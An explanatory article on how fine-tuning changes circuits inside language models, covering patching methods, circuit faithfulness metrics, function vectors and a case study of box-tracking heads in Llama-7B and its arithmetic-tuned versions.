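# How fine-tuning changes the mechanisms inside language models, and what this explains about transfer, forgetting and prompt sensitivity

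## What fine-tuning is and what an account of its mechanism must explain

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a narrower set of data. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers fine-tune these models to make them follow instructions, hold a conversation, solve maths problems or refuse certain requests. It is easy to measure how fine-tuning changes a model's test scores, but much harder to find out what changed inside the network to cause this. Researchers have offered several descriptions of the internal changes, and these do not obviously agree.

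Fine-tuning is most puzzling when it improves a model at a task absent from the training data. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights, on short texts that place seven objects in seven lettered boxes and then ask what one box contains. The model got 66% right, compared with 14% for guessing among the objects. After fine-tuning on synthetic arithmetic, it got 82%. The arithmetic contained no boxes, so the training must have altered something that box-tracking also uses. It may have improved existing mechanisms or added new ones. A good account should also explain why training on one task can ruin performance on another, and why an improvement can vanish when a user rewords the question.

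### The parts of a transformer

Llama-7B is a *transformer*, the design used by nearly all current language models. It reads text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers* that update them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the vector being updated at each token position as the *residual stream*. Each component of a layer takes input from the stream and adds its output back in.

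Each layer contains two kinds of component. An *attention head* moves information from some token positions to others. At position $i$ it gives every position $j$ up to and including $i$ a weight $a_{ij}$, with the weights summing to one, and adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the stream, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix. Separate weights therefore settle where the head looks (the $a_{ij}$) and what it copies from there ($W_{OV}$), and training can change the one without the other. An *MLP layer*, also known as a feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common reading treats it as a memory: the first matrix detects patterns, and the second writes whatever the model associates with them.

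After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and the *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Every component adds its output to the stream, so each logit is roughly a sum of contributions from each head and each MLP layer. The sum is not exact because a normalisation step rescales the stream. Suppose "apple" has a logit of 5.0, "computer" has 4.8 and every other logit is far lower. The probabilities are then 55% and 45%. If fine-tuning adds 3 to the logit of "apple", the probability of "computer" falls to about 4%, even though no component that supports "computer" has changed. A drop in an answer's probability is therefore poor evidence that the components supporting it have weakened.

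Components also read what earlier components wrote, so they can work in sequence. One head might find the position of the right box, and a later head might use that position to retrieve the object. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a given task.

### Changing the weights, or only the prompt

A model gets most of its abilities from *pretraining*, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights in very many small steps so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on much less data. The steps are also smaller, often by a factor of ten to a thousand, according to *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning under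 discussion, so a finished chat assistant counts as a base model if someone trains it further.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) the data are prompts $x$ with example outputs $y$, and training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is large wherever the model gave little probability to the next token of the example. In *reinforcement learning* (RL) the model writes its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. So SFT pulls a model towards text from elsewhere, token by token, while RL reweights what the model already produces. Developers often chain the methods. Tulu-3, an open training recipe that Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed stage by stage, begins with SFT, goes on to direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and ends with RL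 on problems whose answers a program can check.

Any of these methods can update every weight or only a few. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction, $W' = W + BA$, in which $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. In the box experiment, Llama-7B reached 82% both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning on the same arithmetic.

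A model can also learn a task without any change to its weights. In *in-context learning*, it performs a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, often without additional fine-tuning (*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, 2026). Fine-tuning and prompting can have similar effects. Gupta and colleagues studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, made it give way in chat format about as often as a fully tuned assistant. Eight ordinary dialogue turns in the prompt had part of the same effect, raising the rate from 22% to 69% on questions where a tuned model gives way. A theory based only on weight changes would have trouble explaining the effect of those dialogue turns.

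### Transfer, forgetting and prompt sensitivity as measurements

*Transfer* is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures it with an index, which is the average relative gain on the other tasks divided by the average relative gain on maths tasks of the kind the model trained on, times 100. If maths training raised a maths score from 40 to 60 and a reading score from 50 to 55, the relative gains would be 50% and 10%, and the index would be 20. A negative index means that performance on the other tasks fell on average while maths improved.

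Huan and colleagues trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on maths alone. Its average score on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, was 45.7 before training, 21.1 after SFT on long worked solutions, and 53.2 after RL. A second SFT version, trained on answers without the long reasoning, averaged 29.0. It lost less than the first SFT version, yet its index is −250, compared with −41 for the first. The index divides by the gain in maths, and the second version's small gain inflates the result, so the plain scores are a safer guide.

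*Catastrophic forgetting* is a large drop in an earlier ability after training on something new. Average scores can hide part of it, because a model may lose some answers while gaining others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count question by question: forgetting is the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly after it, and the reverse share is *backward transfer*. Imagine 1,000 questions with four options each, of which a model gets 800 right before fine-tuning and 560 after, having lost 300 answers and gained 60. The average falls by 24 points, but forgetting is 30% and backward transfer 6%. Lucky guesses account for some of the lost answers. Harmon and colleagues estimate that part as

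$$\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after and $k$ is the number of options. Here it comes to about 3%, which leaves 27%.

Even the corrected figure does not show whether the knowledge is gone. The model may still store it but no longer use it (*loss of access*), or the stored knowledge or representation may itself have degraded (*erosion*). Harmon and colleagues found a mild case of loss of access when they checked answers by hand. When asked about a US president, a model specialised in code might give an answer and then continue into program text that contained further answers, so the scorer could not easily determine which one to count as the model's answer.

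*Prompt sensitivity* is variation in a model's answers across prompts that ask for the same thing. The simplest measure is the *spread*, which *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines as accuracy under the best of several equivalent formats minus accuracy under the worst. The spread can be large. When Su, Zhang and colleagues changed only the character that separates the examples in a prompt, the scores of three small open models on a broad multiple-choice exam moved by 18 to 29 points (*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, 2025).

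Spread can also miss changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings and gets 70 right under each, but only 50 right under both. The spread is zero, yet 40 questions are answered correctly under one wording and incorrectly under the other. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) argues for measuring sensitivity on individual questions, having found in four models that the interaction between phrasing and the particular question accounts for an average of 54% of the variability per example.

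Some of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured one model's accuracy on school science questions across 12 prompt templates. The standard deviation was 0.28 under a rigid scoring rule, but 0.005 when another language model judged the meaning of the answers. Sensitivity may also be hard to measure in strong models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models were 97–99% accurate on questions from the US law school admission test under every prompt condition. Accuracy that high leaves little room for variation, so the result does not settle how the same models behave on questions that are difficult for them.

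### From scores to causes

All of these measurements are behavioural, because they compare outputs before and after training or across prompts. A mechanistic description has to name the components that changed and show that those changes cause the new scores. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides such work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The usual test is an intervention, such as copying an attention head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model. If the base model then gets the new score, the head's output helps cause that score, regardless of how much the head's own weights changed.

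Looking at the weights alone can mislead, since a large update may leave the outputs unchanged and a small one may shift them considerably. A component can also behave differently because its inputs have changed. Gupta and colleagues identified the attention heads most responsible for following wrong hints. In a tuned model, they replaced the weights that determine where those heads attend and what they output with the base model's weights. The tuned model still followed wrong hints about as often as before, so the difference between the two models lay outside those weights.

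Sharkey and colleagues warn that a single attention head can perform several unrelated functions, and that a network may not divide naturally into heads and layers. A claim that "the same heads" do a task before and after fine-tuning is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that heads are meaningful units.

### Four candidate descriptions

The first description is *strengthening*, in which a circuit that already existed in the base model keeps its function and contributes more to the output after fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues describe box-tracking in roughly this way, and *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar effect, "circuit amplification", in a model trained directly on the task under study.

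Jain and colleagues proposed the idea of a *wrapper*, a small learned transformation on top of an old capability. For example, a model that can count how often one letter appears might learn to add three to that count because the result happens to fit the new data. The wrapper changes the model's output but leaves the old capability in place.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined maths tasks that the base model does badly. It found that a *new circuit* formed during fine-tuning, largely from components already in use, and that connections changed two to three times as much as components. *TuCo* (2025) gives a formal version in which every layer adds the outputs of old and new circuits. However, it measures the fine-tuned layer's output minus the original layer's output on the same input, and this difference can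 be computed whether or not such circuits exist.

Under *competition*, two circuits favour different answers to the same prompt, and strengthening one causes the other to contribute less. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea by tracing the competition between recalling a fact and copying a false statement from the prompt in two models. The study did not fine-tune either model, so extending the idea to fine-tuning is a hypothesis.

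The descriptions can each be true of the same model, for different tasks or even for different parts of one task. They still imply different predictions, which experiments can test.

If fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit, transfer should reach only the tasks that rely on that circuit, so someone who had mapped the base model's circuits could forecast which scores would rise. If it adds a wrapper, transfer should be narrow and sometimes harmful, because a rule such as "count plus three" fails as soon as the coincidence in the training data ends. If it builds a new circuit, another task should benefit only if it can use the new connections, and a map of the base model would be of little help in identifying those tasks. If it changes the competition between circuits, some tasks should improve while those that need the weaker circuit get worse.

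If fine-tuning only strengthens existing circuits, there is no reason to expect much forgetting, so a large drop on unrelated tasks would show that something else had happened. If fine-tuning adds a wrapper, the old ability should return after a few steps of retraining or the removal of a few weights. If it builds a new circuit that overwrites old connections, the old ability would erode, and relearning it might take nearly as long as learning it the first time. If old and new circuits compete, the model would also lose access to the old ability, as with a wrapper, but damping the stronger circuit should bring the old answer back without retraining.

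In the box example, a small change in wording can reverse the answer if the logits are close. When "apple" leads "computer" by 0.2, a rewording that shifts the difference by 0.4 toward "computer" reverses the answer, but when "apple" leads by 3.2, the same rewording leaves the answer unchanged. If fine-tuning changes the competition between two circuits, the model should therefore be most sensitive to wording when they are nearly balanced. If it strengthens a circuit, the model should be less sensitive on any prompt that engages that circuit. Wrappers and new circuits both suggest that the effect of fine-tuning will be limited to prompts that resemble the training data. On other prompts, a model with a wrapper should return to its old skill, whereas a model with a new circuit for a task the base model could not do has no old skill to use.

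## How circuits are found and compared between two models

Testing these predictions requires finding the circuit behind a task and deciding whether the base and fine-tuned models share it. The answer can depend on choices made in both steps, such as which prompts to contrast and how to switch off a component.

### Patching one component at a time

The search for a circuit starts from a pair of prompts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses subject–verb agreement as an example. The *clean* prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are", and the *corrupted* prompt is "The key on the cabinet", which it should continue with "is". The metric is the probability of "are" minus that of "is". A researcher runs the model on both prompts and records its activations, the vectors its components produce.

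In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the clean prompt again but swaps in one component's activation from the corrupted run. If the metric falls, that component carried information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. The researcher can also do the reverse, putting a clean activation into the corrupted run and checking whether this restores the right answer.

A head's output can reach every later component, so activation patching measures all of its effects at once. *Path patching* changes the activation only along a chosen path and leaves the rest of the network untouched, which, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, makes it possible to study how components affect one another. Prakash and colleagues found the box-tracking circuit of Llama-7B this way. They took 300 box texts, made a noisy version of each with a random question, random labels and random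 objects, and gave every path the score

$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}}$$

where $p_{\text{org}}$ is the probability of the correct object in the ordinary run and $p_{\text{patch}}$ is its probability after the patch. If patching lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25.

They worked backwards from the output. The heads with the strongest direct effect on the logits attend to the correct object, such as "apple". Next they looked for heads that affect those heads, and repeated this step until they had four groups. For each link, they noted whether the earlier heads change where the later heads attend or what the later heads copy.

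Path patching ranks attention heads but does not determine how many to include in the circuit; the researchers kept 90. They left every MLP layer in place because they wanted to track how information moves between tokens. Fine-tuning could therefore change an MLP layer without changing the list of heads in a circuit found this way.

### Estimating thousands of patches from gradients

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections, or *edges*, between its components. Patching them one by one takes a separate run for each, and larger models have far more. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the effects together. Take an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, and let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the output of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts. If $L$ is a loss that is low when the model answers correctly, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge is

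$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

The gradient $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the loss as the input to $v$ changes, measured on the clean prompt. EAP estimates the loss at the corrupted value by extending that slope in a straight line. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

EAP's linear estimate can be inaccurate. Suppose an activation is 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss stays flat until the activation drops below 4, then rises steeply. The slope at 10 is zero, so EAP scores the edge at zero even though patching it would greatly increase the loss. EAP can also overestimate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with true patching effects and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects.

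Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over $m$ points between the two prompts:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, so the intermediate points are blends that no text would produce. Some of them fall on the steep part of the curve, so the edge gets a nonzero score. With $m = 5$, the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. On six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the method's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. Circuits built from true patching effects sometimes did better than both.

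EAP-IG also works with *KL divergence*, a general-purpose metric that measures how far the whole probability distribution over next tokens has moved. Plain EAP cannot use this metric because the divergence and its slope are both zero at the clean run. Researchers usually judge the finished circuit by KL divergence as well, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts as an advantage. But a good score then partly reflects that the search optimised the same metric.

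The researcher still has to decide how many edges to keep. Hanna and colleagues aimed to keep 1–2% of edges while preserving at least 85% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues kept 5% for larger models and harder maths tasks. Researchers usually rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, so a circuit can include edges that make the right answer less likely.

### Learning which heads to patch

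Scoring heads one at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination, and it does not show what information each head carries. Prakash and colleagues dealt with both problems by learning a *binary mask*, a set of on–off switches, one per head.

Suppose we run a model on two texts. The first puts a document, a pot and a cross in boxes X, Y and Z and asks about box X. The second puts a book, a cup and a computer in boxes A, B and C and asks about box C. We then copy the outputs of some heads from the second run into the first. The model should answer "computer" if those heads carry the object itself, or "cross", the third object in the first text, if they carry the object's place in the list.

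To find the heads that carry position, the researcher sets "cross" as the target and gives each head $k$ a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1. The head's output becomes

$$(1 - m_k)\,h_k + m_k\,h'_k$$

where $h_k$ comes from the first run and $h'_k$ from the second. Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together to make the target as likely as possible while switching on few heads. In Llama-7B, the group of heads closest to the output carried the object, and most heads in two earlier groups carried its position.

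### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Faithfulness* is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit reproduces on its own. The simplest version is

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)}$$

where $F(M)$ is the model's performance and $F(C)$ is its performance after the researcher switches off everything outside the circuit. Switching a component off, or *ablating* it, can mean setting its output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on a corrupted prompt. Prakash and colleagues used averages for the heads outside their circuit. The circuit got 66% of the box questions right, as did the full model, so its faithfulness was 1.00. Random circuits of the same size got almost none right.

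Hanna and colleagues use a normalised version of faithfulness, which subtracts the model's score on corrupted prompts from both the circuit's score and the model's score on clean prompts before dividing the first by the second. Zero then means that the circuit does no better than the model does on corrupted prompts. If the model scores 0.80 on clean prompts and 0.20 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 0.65 has a simple faithfulness of 0.81 (0.65/0.80) and a normalised faithfulness of 0.75 (0.45/0.60).

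Faithfulness can exceed 1. When Prakash and colleagues took a larger circuit that they had found in an arithmetic-tuned model and tested it in base Llama-7B, it got 77% right against the full model's 66%, a faithfulness of 1.17. So some of the heads outside the circuit had been lowering the score. The researchers suspect *negative heads*, which work against the correct object. A value above 1 is therefore a warning that the circuit omits something the model does on this task. Wang and colleagues use a formula that hides the warning:

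$$\left(1 - \frac{|F(M) - F(C)|}{F(M)}\right) \times 100\%$$

It treats overshooting and undershooting alike and cannot exceed 100%. Applied to the same two accuracies, it gives 83%.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts of the mechanism. *Completeness* tests for this by removing the same set of components $K$ from both the circuit and the model. If the circuit is complete, the difference

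$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be close to zero for every $K$. The box circuit fails this test despite its perfect faithfulness. Without the group of heads nearest the output, the circuit gets nothing right, but the full model still gets 19%. Other heads must be able to do some of the work. They may include *backup heads*, which become active only when the usual heads are missing.

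*Minimality* means that every component in the circuit is needed. To test each head, Prakash and colleagues first removed similar heads that might mask its contribution, then measured how much the circuit's performance fell when they removed that head too. They dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, which cut the circuit from 90 heads to 72.

### Comparing the base model with the tuned model

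The most direct way to compare two models is to measure the faithfulness of the base model's circuit in the tuned model. A high value shows that the old components are still nearly enough for the task. A lower value is harder to interpret because the denominator, the full model's performance, has also changed. In the arithmetic-tuned models, the box circuit's accuracy rose from 66% to 72–73%, but its faithfulness fell from 1.00 to 0.88–0.89 because the full models improved even more.

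Another option is to search for a circuit in each model separately and measure the overlap, often with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of components or edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Differences in size lower the score, even when the larger circuit contains most of the smaller one. For example, the circuit in one model fine-tuned on arithmetic had 175 heads and contained 54 of the 72 heads (75%) in the base model's circuit, but the Jaccard similarity was only 54/193, or 0.28.

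Circuit sizes partly reflect the researchers' choices. Prakash and colleagues began with 90 heads in the base model and 200 in the tuned one before pruning, so the tuned model's larger circuit is weaker evidence of added components than it appears. Comparisons also depend on whether researchers count components or edges. A component stays in an edge-based circuit as long as one of its edges does, so edges should turn over faster than components even without fine-tuning.

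Measuring change also requires a baseline, because two searches in the same model rarely find identical circuits. Wang and colleagues altered between 10% and 90% of their maths data, for example by changing 7+12 to 7+15, then searched again and measured the Jaccard similarity of the circuits' edges. A difference between the base and fine-tuned circuits means little unless it is larger than the difference these alterations produce within one model.

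Overlap with a known circuit doesn't guarantee faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG both recovered most of the components in known circuits, but the circuits they produced differed in faithfulness.

*Cross-model activation patching*, the test mentioned earlier, copies a component's output from one model into the other on the same prompt. Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs from the arithmetic-tuned models into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the group of heads nearest the model's output was enough to raise Llama-7B to the tuned models' accuracy. Patching can work only if both models encode the information in compatible ways, which is not guaranteed after fine-tuning. If a patch fails, either the head does not matter or the encoding has changed.

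A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information, such as the kind of task, from an activation. Researchers can train a probe on the base model and test it on the tuned one to see whether the information is still there in the same form. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026), probes on small sets of heads identified the type of prompt with 76–93% accuracy in three models, but this did not show whether the models used that information.

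Some comparisons need no circuit. The simplest subtracts the base model's activation from the tuned model's at the same layer and token, then averages the difference over many texts. Adding the resulting vector to the base model's activations shows what effect it has on the output. A *crosscoder* is a separate network that learns a shared dictionary for the activations of both models:

$$a_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad a_{\text{tuned}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{tuned}}$$

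Each dictionary item $i$ has one strength $f_i$ for a given piece of text but a separate direction $d_i$ in each model. If an item's base direction is close to zero, fine-tuning may have introduced the item. The near-zero direction may also be an artefact, because the training favours short descriptions and can push a weak direction to zero even when the base model represents the concept. With either method, researchers still need to intervene on the model to show that its answers depend on the difference.

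### Extracting a function vector

A *function vector* summarises a whole task, such as giving opposites, in one vector, which makes it convenient to compare before and after fine-tuning. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

The researcher first collects prompts with correct examples, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", and records every head's output at the last token. Averaging over the prompts gives a vector $\bar h_{lk}$ for head $k$ in layer $l$. The researcher then shuffles the answers, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, big:", which usually makes the model fail. Into these broken prompts goes the average output of one head at a time. The head's causal effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

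$$\text{CE}_{lk} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ h_{lk} \to \bar h_{lk}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Jiang and colleagues keep the set $S$ of ten heads with the largest effects and add up their averages:

$$\theta = \sum_{(l,k)\in S} \bar h_{lk}$$

Adding $\theta$ to the model's activations on the bare prompt "big:" should make "small" more likely. A similar vector that Quirke built from in-context examples raised one model's success rate on comparison questions from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the task, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

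If the base model's function vector still triggers the task in the tuned model, fine-tuning has preserved the components that respond to it. A new vector extracted after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the ten best heads may be different ones. A change in the vector could come from different heads or from new outputs of the old heads, and telling these apart requires comparing the models with the set of heads held fixed.

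### Same components, same function, same causal weight

The statement that two models "use the same circuit" can mean that the same components do the task, that they do it in the same way, or that they contribute equally to the answer. These claims are independent. Imagine a base model in which a single head finds the object in the box, and three fine-tuned versions of it:

| Model | Head that finds the object | What the head relies on | Amount it adds to the logit of "apple" |
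|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Head 5 | Position in the list | 2 |
| Version P | Head 5 | Box label | 4 |
| Version Q | Head 9 | Position in the list | 4 |
| Version R | Head 9 | Box label | 2 |

P shares only its component with the base model, Q only its function, and R only its causal weight. All four models answer "apple", and the one-head circuit in each could be perfectly faithful. Comparing circuits by overlap would match P with the base model, using a mask trained with position as its target would match Q with it, and comparing the size of the patching effect would match R with it. In strengthening, as defined earlier, head 5 would still rely on position but add 4.

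Much of the apparent conflict between studies of fine-tuning comes from whether they focus on a circuit's structure or also test its function. Wang and colleagues infer a new circuit mainly from changed edges, the connections between components. Prakash and colleagues also tested function, so both could be right about the same model.

Path-patching scores measure a head's causal weight by the relative change in probability when the head is removed, which can mislead when comparing two models. Suppose "apple" leads the only other likely token by 0.2 logits, and one head adds 2 logits to that lead. Removing the head cuts the probability of "apple" from 55% to 14%, a score of −0.74. If fine-tuning raises the lead to 5.2 logits by other means, removing the same head cuts the probability from 99.5% to 96%, a score of −0.03. The score falls almost to zero even though the head adds 2 logits in both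 models. Comparisons of causal weight between models should therefore use logits.

### How far to trust a circuit

The circuit a researcher finds depends on the contrast they chose. In the agreement example, components that detect that a verb should come next have similar activations in both runs, so patching them changes little and the search leaves them out. For addition and subtraction, Wang and colleagues made corrupted prompts by changing the operation. Everything the model computes before the plus or minus sign is identical in both runs, so their circuit is partly one for telling addition from subtraction. Fine-tuning could improve how the model handles the numbers themselves without changing this circuit much.

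Ablation can also mislead. Setting a component's output to zero may push later components outside their normal working range and break the model, even if the ablated component was unimportant. Hanna and colleagues therefore prefer to replace the output with values from corrupted prompts. Backup heads cause the opposite error, because an important head can look dispensable when another head takes over after the ablation.

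Researchers often assign a role to a head because removing it damages a task, a probe can read task information from it, and restoring its activation repairs the damage. Quirke added a harder test, which moves the activation into a different prompt and checks whether the computation moves with it. One head in a Qwen model with seven billion weights seemed to handle sums with clock times, and restoring its activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. But the harder test showed that the head carried something general about the prompt, not the instruction to add. Moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, while using an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34.

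None of the heads Quirke tested this way passed. Quirke ran the full test on about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, in models of seven to eight billion weights, and did not examine MLP layers. Quirke does not conclude that movable instructions are absent, because no control showed that the test would detect such an instruction in a real model's heads when the prompt asks for something else.

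The box-tracking evidence meets this standard better than most. The mask experiment already moves activations between prompts, and the predicted answer, "cross", is correct for neither of them. If the activations had simply leaked the other prompt's answer, the model would have produced "computer". The experiment shows that the heads carry a position, but not that they select a computation.

The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also stopped making a full explanation of a model their main aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team now favours research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will become a less reliable way to catch problems. Google DeepMind's team described its similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering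 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Comparing two models does not require a complete account, since a study can establish that one group of heads changed its contribution without explaining the rest of the network. The unexplained part still matters, however, when the circuit recovers only some of the tuned model's improvement.

Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons, the units inside MLP layers, are understandable as they stand, even in models with trillions of weights. If he is right, researchers could compare a base model and its fine-tuned version neuron by neuron, including in the MLP layers that the box-tracking study did not examine.

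## Whether fine-tuning strengthens an old circuit or builds a new one

A test for strengthening can start from the base model's circuit $C$ and measure how much of the full model's improvement that circuit reproduces on its own:

$$s = \frac{F_{\text{tuned}}(C) - F_{\text{base}}(C)}{F_{\text{tuned}}(M) - F_{\text{base}}(M)}$$

If $s$ is close to 1 and the components still have the same functions as before, fine-tuning has strengthened the circuit. A value of $s$ near zero, or evidence that the same components now do something different, would refute this.

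Many results fall between strengthening an old circuit and building a new one. Heads outside $C$ may start doing the same job as the heads inside it, which we call *recruitment*. Recruitment doesn't produce a new circuit in the full sense, because the model still solves the task by the same steps, only with more components.

### The four steps of box-tracking

Prakash and colleagues use texts that name each object before its box, as in "the apple is in Box F", but they word the question in the opposite order, as "Box F contains the". The model therefore cannot answer by finding an identical phrase and copying the next word.

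The circuit in Llama-7B has 72 heads, which work in four steps. Five *Structure Reader* heads work at the first mention of "F" and collect information from the statement around it. At the second mention of "F", 20 *Position Detector* heads use this information to compute the right object's position in the list. Seven *Position Transmitter* heads carry that position to the last token. There, 40 *Value Fetcher* heads use it to attend to the right object, "apple", and copy it to the output. A few heads belong to more than one group, and one in layer 11 belongs to three.

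The evidence is stronger for some of these roles than for others. In the mask experiments, all 40 Value Fetchers carried the object, while 5 of the 7 Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Detectors carried its position. The researchers named the Structure Readers after the tokens they attend to, because no test revealed what they carry. A separate check supports the overall route. Blocking attention from the last token to the second "F" lowered accuracy in the early layers, and blocking its attention to "apple" lowered accuracy in the later ones, while blocking its attention to a random token did not lower accuracy.

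They then tested the same 72 heads, with no adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | The 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None (base model) | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

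Training on conversations barely changed either score, so only the two arithmetic models are useful for studying what changes inside a model when it improves. In both, the heads in the old circuit still carry the same kinds of information, but the Value Fetchers work better, by as much as 20% in Goat-7B.

### How much of the gain the old heads explain

Goat-7B gained 16 points over Llama-7B, but the old heads alone gained only 7, so their share of the gain is $s = 0.44$. In FLoat-7B the old heads gained 6 points, which gives $s = 0.38$. These shares are rough because each accuracy comes from 500 texts and has a standard error of about two points. But the 9-point gap between the old heads and all of Goat-7B is too large to be chance.

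Even 0.44 may overstate the heads' contribution. The researchers left every MLP layer switched on, so improved MLP layers could account for some of the 7 points. The figure could also be too low, because the old heads may work better when the heads around them are running normally.

To see where the rest of the gain came from, Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the tuned models and found 175 heads in each. In Goat-7B, the Value Fetchers grew from 40 to 68, the Transmitters from 7 to 28, the Detectors from 20 to 40 and the Structure Readers from 5 to 39. They conclude that the added heads do exactly what the old ones did, which would make this a case of recruitment. But the masks assigned a tested function to only 89 of Goat-7B's 175 heads, compared with 59 of the 72 in Llama-7B. The masks favour small sets, so some of the other heads may be redundant. Still, nobody has identified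 the function of the Structure Readers, which grew most in proportion.

Some of the added heads could evidently help with the task before fine-tuning. Goat-7B's circuit gets 77% right inside the untouched Llama-7B. Switching off the heads outside this circuit therefore recovers 11 of the 16 points without changing any weights, so fine-tuning may work partly by reducing interference from those heads. But the effect is fragile. FLoat-7B's circuit has the same number of heads and gets only 69% right in Llama-7B.

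Fine-tuning can also shrink circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used the same search procedure and stopping rule before and after training, and found that circuits after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning were about half the size of those in the frozen model. The growth from 72 to 175 heads, which partly reflects hand-picked starting sizes, may therefore not be typical.

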